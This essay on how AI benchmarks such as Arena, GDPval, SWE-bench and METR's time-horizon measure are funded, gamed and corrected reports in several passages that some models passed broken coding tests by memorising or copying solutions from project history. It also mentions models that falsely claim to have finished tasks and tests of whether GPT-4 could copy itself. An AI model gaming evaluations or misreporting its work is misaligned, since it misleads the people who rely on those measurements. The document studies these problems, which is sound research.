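The project became a company in April 2025, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Bort (2026) reports in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* that it raised $100 million in May at a $600 million valuation. That September the company, then called LMArena, launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for "enterprises, model labs, and developers". In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation, from investors that included the University of California's fund, and shortened its name to Arena.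 *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts its annualized revenue at $30 million in January and its valuation in the October round at $3.1 billion.

Arena also got around the problem Esposito and Zhang described, that a benchmark's producer can't charge most of the people who benefit from it. It gives away the ranking, which attracts voters, and sells detailed analysis of their preferences. The revenue has paid for upkeep and for a large expansion into testing coding, document analysis and factual accuracy. HELM offered its results free and had nothing comparable to sell.

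### Using a language model as the judge

Collecting thousands of votes takes too long for a team that changes its product every day. Even before Arena, LMSYS had used a faster method called model-graded evaluation. A tester gives a language model a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and the model returns a score or a preference. To assess Vicuna, LMSYS had GPT-4 write the questions and grade the answers. By June 2023 the Arena leaderboard included MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations with GPT-4 as the grader, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)*.

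The group's accompanying paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4's preferences with people's. Leaving out ties, they agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the paper also measured several biases:

- When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Two weaker judges did so less than half the time.
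- When they padded an answer by rewording its own list and adding the repetition, the weaker judges preferred the padded version in 91% of cases. GPT-4 did so in about 9%.
- GPT-4 and Claude seemed to favour their own answers, though there was too little data to be sure.

These figures describe the judges of 2023, and some of their faults are easy to fix. For example, a tester can run each comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

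Product teams took up the method mainly because it is cheap. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a 2024 survey, describes it as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very expensive to collect. A company with a customer-service chatbot can write down what it wants, such as politeness and the correct refund policy, and have a judge check thousands of answers after every change. If the judge is slightly too generous to both the old version and the new one, the comparison may still be sound, but a version that merely writes longer answers could look better than it is.

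### A test of paid work

OpenAI built and paid for GDPval, which comes closer to testing what business customers want to know, which is whether a model can do work that people are paid for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. This was a clear gain in realism, because complete real-world tasks were rare in the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed.

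Grading followed the same principle as Arena, but the voters were experts from the relevant occupation, who compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best at launch, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported a figure of about 71% when it announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

OpenAI also released 220 of the tasks and an automated grader. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader is therefore a decent substitute, but experts often disagree about which work is better. Models also did better when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them more context or had them reason for longer.

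The paper presents GDPval as research into real-world abilities. But evidence that a model can match an experienced professional also helps a company sell the model, as coding scores do, so the company has an obvious reason to fund such research whatever governments do.

### When a ranking is worth money

The same commercial value gives companies a reason to game the tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of 2 million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which builds competing models and had entered several in Arena. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of their models to voters unusually rarely.

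"The Leaderboard Illusion" used a sample of votes from early 2025 to identify 27 private versions that Meta tested just before releasing its Llama 4 models, and ten that Google tested. A provider could see how each version scored and publish only the best score. Even if all the versions were equally good, some would score higher by luck, so choosing the highest score would improve the provider's ranking.

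To test this, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the practice, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the benefit, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

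Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the real benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrank towards zero as new votes arrived. It said the identical copies differed by no more than chance would explain. It also said that any provider could test privately, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

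Arena's figure is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would on average be rated about 14 points too high (2.25 standard errors), which would raise its predicted share of votes against an equally good model from 50% to 52%. Arena is probably also right about the identical copies, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a provider exploits chance differences when it publishes only its best score.

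Larger gains require versions that really differ. Arena regards this as a benefit, since private testing then helps a company find its best model. But the best model for Arena's voters may not be the best for anyone else. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, users were puzzled because it didn't seem that good. Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. More votes would not have corrected this, because people were voting on a different model.

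Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. To test whether such data helped, they trained three versions of a small model. As the share of Arena data in the training mix rose from zero to 30% and then 70%, the model's win rate against a Meta model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. Arena objected that this experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model instead of human voters. The objection is fair, although ArenaHard's rankings track Arena's closely. The experiment shows that a developer can raise a model's score on this kind of test without improving the model generally, but it doesn't establish how far anyone did so on Arena itself.

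Arena's reply says that it shows the best models more often "to improve the user experience". Chiang and colleagues had designed their rule for which models to show with a different goal, reducing uncertainty in the rankings. Arena depends on unpaid voters and has to keep them interested, and here that need apparently took priority over statistical efficiency.

Still, Arena agreed to label retired models clearly. It also promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Defenders of dangerous capability evaluations expect high stakes to expose weak tests and get them fixed. Commercial stakes did some of that here, with a competitor looking for the faults and no regulator involved, but they had also encouraged the gaming.

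### Would secret questions help?

A common defence against gaming is to keep a test's questions private. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, explored the consequences in a simulated market. The Stanford-led team's simulation included six AI companies, 13 benchmarks, 51 consumer groups, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and the media. Language models played the companies' strategy teams, the funders and the regulator over 40 monthly rounds. The team measured the gap between each benchmark's published scores and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs it matched best.

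Moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened because private tests were assumed to reward a slightly different mix of abilities from the public versions. For example, the public clinical test mainly rewarded knowledge, while the private version gave more credit for general reasoning, in which the simulated companies had invested more heavily. The change raised their scores without serving consumers any better.

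The simulation generates hypotheses and is not evidence about real firms. Dave and colleagues chose the abilities, the consumers' needs and how private tests differed from public ones, and they write that the simulation "predicts no real market". The results also depend on which consumers are included. When the researchers included only the consumers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched from narrowing to widening or the reverse.

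They also tried a version in which companies paid the evaluator and could submit several models, much as critics describe Arena. The average gap widened slightly in both runs with language models. Two runs are far too few to draw a conclusion, but researchers could look for the same pattern on real leaderboards.

### What customers pay to measure

Commercial demand funds measurements that help people choose or sell a product. Arena measures what users prefer. GDPval measures whether a model's work is useful, and Patwardhan and colleagues also analysed whether a model with human oversight could do that work faster and more cheaply than an expert alone. Buyers can check these results against their own experience, which gives sellers some reason to get them right.

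Rare but severe harms barely affect Arena ratings. Suppose a model gives one disastrous answer in every 100,000 conversations and loses the vote each time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this would lower its rating by less than a hundredth of a point. This also assumes that the voter objects, but someone who wants help with a weapon would presumably vote for the model that helped, and the victims would have no vote.

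Companies do pay for some safety testing. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reports that Alice, a firm that attacks models to find their weaknesses, raised $140 million in 2026 and that its clients include Anthropic, Google and Cohere. In October Arena added an alignment ranking. It covers models that take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task, according to 杨 (2026), in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*. Customers notice these failures and blame the company that sold them the model. Tests for catastrophic misuse have no obvious buyer, as Leicht's distinction would suggest, because most of the people at risk are not customers and an alarming result could delay the product.

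## SWE-bench and its corrected versions

Companies that sell AI coding tools want to know how well their models program. So do people who worry about AI systems acting on their own, because a model that can do a software engineer's job could do many other things without supervision. For about two years, both groups relied on SWE-bench. Academics at Princeton built it in 2023, and OpenAI corrected it in 2024, citing a safety reason. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, released a harder successor in 2025.

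### How a bug report becomes a test

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, anyone can report a bug or request a feature by opening an "issue". A programmer who resolves the issue submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes that often includes automated tests of the new behaviour. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects in the Python programming language. They selected those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only the pull requests for which at least one test went from failing to passing. The remaining 2,294 became the benchmark's tasks.

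A model receives the issue text and the code from before the original fix, but not the tests. Its fix has to pass the tests that the original fix passed, plus others that check whether it has broken anything else. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average human fix changes about 33 of them. Claude 2, the best model at the time, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

SWE-bench was much more realistic than older coding tests, which mostly required a few lines of self-contained code. It also took little work to create, because the projects' programmers had already written both the answers and the tests used to check them.

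Jimenez and colleagues gave scientific and commercial reasons for building SWE-bench. Models had saturated the existing benchmarks, and companies were putting models into products such as coding assistants. They hoped that progress on SWE-bench would make models more "practical, intelligent, and autonomous", so they saw autonomy as a goal and not a danger. The US National Science Foundation and the software company Oracle supported the team.

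Most people ignored SWE-bench for its first few months, according to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*. That changed in March 2024, when the startup Cognition launched the coding agent Devin and stated in its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues. Other companies then began competing for the top score.

### Why some tasks were unfair

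Programmers write tests to check a particular change, for colleagues who took part in the discussion, but a model is given only the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they had missed something. To pass the hidden test, a model had to make the function issue a warning with exact wording, including the version numbers in which the setting would disappear. The maintainers had agreed on that wording in a discussion the model couldn't read.

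An impossible task barely affects a ranking of models, because every model fails it. But it makes every model look weaker than it is, which matters more to someone who wants to know how close a model is to a particular level of ability.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released the correction on August 13, 2024, and presented it as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In the framework's risk category for model autonomy, the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" level. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track that ability but found that the benchmark systematically underestimated it.

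OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or 3, or flagged another major problem. Reviewers faulted the issue text in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%. In all, OpenAI rejected 68.3% of the sample.

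That left about 540 tasks, from which OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers had also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced developer. METR, a testing organisation, later used those estimates to check its measure of AI progress. OpenAI published all the ratings and worked with the Princeton team on more reliable software for running the test.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one. If the 500 tasks are typical of the sound ones, GPT-4o would have solved about 8% of the rejected tasks, so the filter removed at least some solvable tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict.

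### Safety purpose or marketing

The evidence for the stated purpose is fairly good. The announcement mentions the framework in its first sentence. OpenAI's Olivia Watkins gave the same account 18 months later in an interview for Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, saying that staff noticed the faulty tasks when OpenAI looked at SWE-bench as a test to track under the framework. The purpose also fits the correction OpenAI made, because impossible tasks are a bigger problem for safety testers than for customers comparing models.

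But a higher score was also good for business. GPT-4o's result doubled without any change to the model, and an AI that fixes a third of real bugs is easier to sell than one that fixes a sixth. OpenAI said that its goal was "not to inflate benchmark scores", and offered some evidence. Scores rose within each difficulty group, most clearly among the easier tasks, as would be expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks. Simply removing hard tasks would have left scores within each group unchanged. OpenAI also released the new test for free, so its competitors' scores benefited too.

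The correction made SWE-bench a more valid test but did not tie it to a definite governance decision. The announcement gives no score that would count as Medium risk, and OpenAI describes SWE-bench as one of several tests for that level.

Governance demand and research incentives were both reasons to remove unfair tasks, so the 2024 correction does little to show which mattered more. Contamination is a better test because it raises scores, and companies have little marketing reason to object to higher scores. When OpenAI announced the correction, it warned that training data from the internet probably included the tasks, which came from public code, but it continued to report the scores.

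### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified scores became a standard part of new model announcements. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. It published its findings on February 23 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

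The company took the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the total, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details of implementation. For one task in a tool called pylint, the tests loaded a function named "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the issue.
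- In 18.8% the tests were too wide and checked for features nobody had requested. One pull request had fixed three separate issues, but the model saw the text of only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These shares amount to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the whole test. A model with no inside knowledge and no luck could therefore score at most about 84%, and the leading model had already scored 80.9%. The true ceiling may be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Other estimates had been more favourable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier error estimate of 5–10%, and according to Latent Space, SWE-bench's creators put the ceiling at 87–95%.

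OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from a later release of the software. Those 31 tasks were worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

To look for contamination in other models, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce what it had memorized. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from one of the original fixes word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced another fix, including the line numbers. Every model tested reproduced similar details for some tasks. This is strong evidence that each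 had seen part of the test in training, but it doesn't measure how much contamination raised any model's score.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place.

### Scale AI's replacement

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had already tried to fix most of these problems in *SWE-Bench Pro*. Their test has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Scale published 731 of the tasks and kept 858 private to check later whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones. The other 276 come from private code that Scale bought from startups. The tasks also require much larger changes, averaging 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines.

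To limit contamination, Scale took its public tasks from projects with "copyleft" licences, which can require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their own code on the same terms. Scale expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, but a licence can't keep code out of a training set. To deal with narrow tests, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names that the tests would look for. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, so much of a coding score can evidently depend on whether the model knows what the tests require.

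The paper describes every task as "human-verified". OpenAI then examined the public set in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8, 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the description called for a single space but the hidden test required two. The article includes no response from Scale.

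By then the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is higher than it should be if roughly 30% of the tasks are broken. Even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, and a score of 80.3% means passing about 587, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix would pass, but the agents found this to be the main fault in only about 30. The other passes probably came from good guesses, memory or cheating. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models were copying the solution from the project's own history.

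OpenAI stood to gain from the test's decline. In Artificial Analysis's index, its Codex coding agent, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro, Codex rose from 65 to 76 overall and passed a version of Anthropic's Claude Code. This incentive is a reason to want outside confirmation of the audit, but not to dismiss it. In February OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro even though, as Latent Space noted, Google's Gemini 3 was ahead of OpenAI's models on it.

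### Did the framework cause the corrections?

Governance had no visible role in the creation of SWE-bench. The Princeton team published it in October 2023, two months before OpenAI released the first version of its framework, and neither the team's stated aims nor its funding related to safety rules. Scale's paper gives commercial reasons for its test, mainly the need for tasks that resemble industrial software work. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, then adopted Scale's test for its public dashboard to "ground AI safety discussions", according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

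The 2024 correction is the best evidence for the defenders of dangerous capability evaluations because it closely matches the process they predict. A company had a safety use in mind for a test, examined it carefully, found serious faults and paid to remove them. But the company also sells coding tools, so its spending doesn't show whether safety was the decisive reason. Mia Glaese, who helped create SWE-bench Verified, told Latent Space in 2026 that her teams at OpenAI were Codex, human data and alignment. With one executive responsible for both the coding product and alignment research, it is hard to say which of them a better coding test was for.

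Someone else would probably have corrected SWE-bench before long if OpenAI hadn't. OpenAI credits the creators of Agentless, an open-source coding system, with concurrent work on the same faults. Scale paid for its own human checks a year later, though it had OpenAI's example. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark for which a small company was licensing private business code by September 2026. That work had no apparent governance purpose.

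Timing is better evidence here than stated motives. OpenAI had a policy on severe risks throughout the 18 months between SWE-bench Verified's release and withdrawal, and it knew about the danger of contamination from the start. If using a test for safety were enough to keep it accurate, regular checks should have followed. The large audit came only when scores had stalled and the test could no longer distinguish the leading models, which is when product teams and customers would also have lost patience with it. Part of the delay has a more innocent explanation. Watkins pointed out that faults are much easier to find by studying a capable model's failed attempts, and few such models existed in 2024.

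The framework therefore probably brought the first correction forward, perhaps by several months, and made it more thorough. Companies in the coding market would have funded a similar correction once the faults began to affect rankings. The later audits are harder to credit to governance. OpenAI cited the framework again in July 2026, but it also cited the need to track its models' progress and set research priorities.

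### Who looks after a shared test

While SWE-bench Verified was in use, its users mostly repaired their own copies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks wouldn't run reliably on a particular company's computers. Epoch itself uses 484 and deletes each project's later history so that models can't look up the answer. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, described the official leaderboard as "infrequently updated", and many of the scores people quoted came from the companies selling the models.

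OpenAI's final audit also left the test unrepaired. In 2024 the company had released every reviewer's rating, so anyone could check its work or choose a different cutoff. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that in 2026 OpenAI published its findings on both tests but not the labels for individual tasks. Other people therefore can't remove the faulty tasks and recalculate the scores. The academics who checked MMLU, by contrast, released their corrections.

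Demand for coding tests is strong enough that replacements arrive quickly. They deal with contamination in different ways, each with a drawback. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes SWE-rebench, which automatically collects new tasks from GitHub. Its tasks are fresh, but checking each one by hand, as OpenAI did in 2024, would be slow and expensive. DeepSWE, which Artificial Analysis chose to replace SWE-bench Pro, has original tasks with newly written solutions, but only 113 of them, so a score of 70% has a standard error of more than four percentage points. Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Specific Labs ran each system on them repeatedly, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs but not the effect of choosing those ten tasks.

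Companies are also turning to tests that outsiders cannot inspect. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how it had been checked. The same announcement reported a score on SWE-bench Pro, with a footnote about evidence of memorisation on that benchmark.

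## METR's time horizon measure

A coding benchmark such as SWE-bench separates the best models for a year or two, and its scores can't be converted into scores on the benchmark that replaces it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for catastrophic risks, uses a scale that can in principle outlast any particular set of tasks. The scale rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people an hour, it has a 50% time horizon of one hour. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026.

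METR sells no AI products, and its founders started it because they worried about dangerous AI. If governance demand improves evaluation methods anywhere, it should have done so at METR.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. They combined 170 tasks from three suites:

- HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a minute, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, and the longest take around 30 hours.
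- RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, each meant to take an expert about eight hours.
- SWAA supplied 66 tiny steps in a programmer's work, lasting between one and 30 seconds. In one, the test-taker picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

METR added the very short tasks to extend the trend back to 2019. Models from before 2023 failed every task that takes a person more than a minute, so they would all have scored zero on HCAST alone.

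To find out how long each task takes, METR drew on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, it hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. On HCAST, it recorded their screens and paid them bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR's researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

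The team ran 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on the tasks, usually about eight times per task. Models succeeded less often as tasks got longer, and the team fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = logistic(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, x is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

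Suppose a model has a 60-minute horizon and β is 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so x is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and the model succeeds about 77% of the time. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so x is −1.2 and the success rate is 23%. An 80% success rate requires an x of about 1.39, so the task must be 2.3 halvings shorter than the horizon, or about 12 minutes. A model with a one-hour horizon is therefore fairly dependable only on much shorter tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%.

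The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

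Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, and the points fell close to a straight line. The horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249). If that continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

The formula is related to item response theory, but it uses the time a task takes humans in place of an estimated difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this link to an external scale the plot's key idea, although a well-known system for measuring reading ability had done something similar. The link makes the result easy to interpret and lets METR compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which no single exam could usefully do.

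### Why METR built it

Kwa and colleagues write on the paper's first page that many leading developers have committed to using measured capabilities to decide which safeguards they need, and that good benchmarks are the foundation of responsible AI governance. This governance reason was recorded at the time, so it's better evidence than anyone's later recollection. But the abstract opens with a scientific problem, which is that it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work, and the introduction adds that benchmarks were saturating faster and faster. Any researcher might have wanted to fix those problems, even without a safety policy in mind.

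Governance had a clearer effect on RE-Bench. METR began its 2024 paper on the benchmark by observing that companies' safety policies treated the automation of AI research as an important capability to anticipate, and that few tests for it existed. The policies had helped METR decide what to test, which is one of the benefits Karnofsky expected from them.

The central idea came from AI forecasting. Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had related the computing power used in training to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks AI would need to do to transform the world. Richard Ngo had proposed rating AI by how much time human experts would need to outperform it. Kwa and colleagues cite all three and say their own contribution was to measure how success relates to task length.

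METR is also older than the company commitments its paper cites. It began as ARC Evals, a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. In early 2023 the team tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework that September, and the team had helped develop the idea of such frameworks. In December, ARC Evals became independent and took the name METR.

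Donations pay for METR's work. It doesn't charge AI companies for evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. In 2024, METR received a gift of about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run by the conference organisation TED. Donors of this kind want to reduce catastrophic risk, and using test results to inform rules is only one way to do that.

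Somebody other than METR could have built the time horizon measure, and most of the ingredients were available. The human attempts were expensive, but a company could easily have afforded them. At the rate of about $144 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use for a software engineer elsewhere in the paper, 2,529 hours would cost roughly $360,000. OpenAI paid for expert work on GDPval later the same year. It had also collected time estimates for SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but did not turn them into a measure of this kind. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as a major alternative, combines many benchmarks into one score without tying it to human time.

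### The argument over safety resources

In 2026, commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued about whether the safety movement had built organisations like METR in the hope of regulation. The argument began after Karnofsky published *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, said that about three years earlier the movement could have asked governments to slow AI down directly. Instead, by his estimate, it put around 60% of its talent and funding into conditional commitments, under which companies or governments would act if a model crossed a danger threshold. METR and Apollo Research were supposed to supply the "ifs", and people working in companies and governments would supply the "thens". Habryka called the effort a huge waste and said there were still no clear capability evaluations and no binding commitments attached to them.

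Karnofsky replied that interest in evaluations came before the idea of conditional commitments and had attracted more resources at almost every point. He said evaluations had benefits that didn't depend on the commitments, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. He conceded that some of the original hopes for company scaling policies now looked untenable.

Barnes said METR's purpose was to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. She wanted an independent group of experts who could keep telling people how dangerous current AI systems are, and who would explain rather than persuade. She thought this purpose had been fairly constant, but said she might have emphasised conditional commitments more in the past. She said only two or three of METR's employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another commenter named 14 staff members with long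 histories in the movement. Barnes replied that many of them had been students, grantmakers or part-time researchers, so the two were partly counting different things.

Nobody in the exchange produced a budget, and Habryka's 60% is a guess by a critic of the strategy. Barnes and Karnofsky were defending projects they had helped to create. Karnofsky is right about the order of events at METR, though, because ARC Evals was testing GPT-4 before any company had a framework. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) is also consistent with what Barnes said. It describes METR's capabilities work as aiming for better predictors of abilities that could lead to a loss of control over AI, and a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world ability.

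Fear of a catastrophe explains METR's existence better than governance demand does. The two are easy to confuse because people who fear a catastrophe often also campaign for rules, but they may want to measure the danger even where no rules exist.

### What critics say, and METR's answers

The most common criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. They come with complete instructions, are scored automatically, and don't change while the model works. Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. The average was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After adjusting for task length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Models had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the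 tidier ones, but none of the tasks was as messy as a research project.

METR now warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that models do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test. Company data also suggest that models do worse in real work than METR's trend implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of that trend with OpenAI's and Google's reports of AI use by their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the extrapolations from a different index, not from METR's measurements of those models, and because some of the staff's requests may have been impossible. However, METR's own results on messiness give reason to expect a gap in this direction.

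Another complaint is that the people METR compares models with are slower than experienced employees. When METR gave its contractors real problems from its own code, they took between five and 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An eight-hour horizon measured against contractors might therefore be less than two hours measured against experienced employees. METR responds by interpreting the horizon as the time a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project would need. That's reasonable, but headlines about "eight hours of human work" rarely mention it.

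METR also counts only successful attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, used METR's data and found that including failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The same analysis found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

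Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found a subtler problem with METR's formula, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, then climbed steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though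 both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The shortage of long tasks has been the hardest problem to fix. The original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and *How to game the METR plot* argued that luck or overfitting on a few of them could greatly raise a model's horizon. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more. This narrowed the estimated range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 2–21 hours to 3–12 hours. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others.

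The new tasks also shortened the doubling time measured from 2023, from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for GPT-4 went down and those for newer models went up. METR attributes these changes to a slightly different mix of task difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing tasks. In the same update, METR switched from its own testing software to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Government money thus improved the tools for measuring the time horizon, but the two programs gave similar results.

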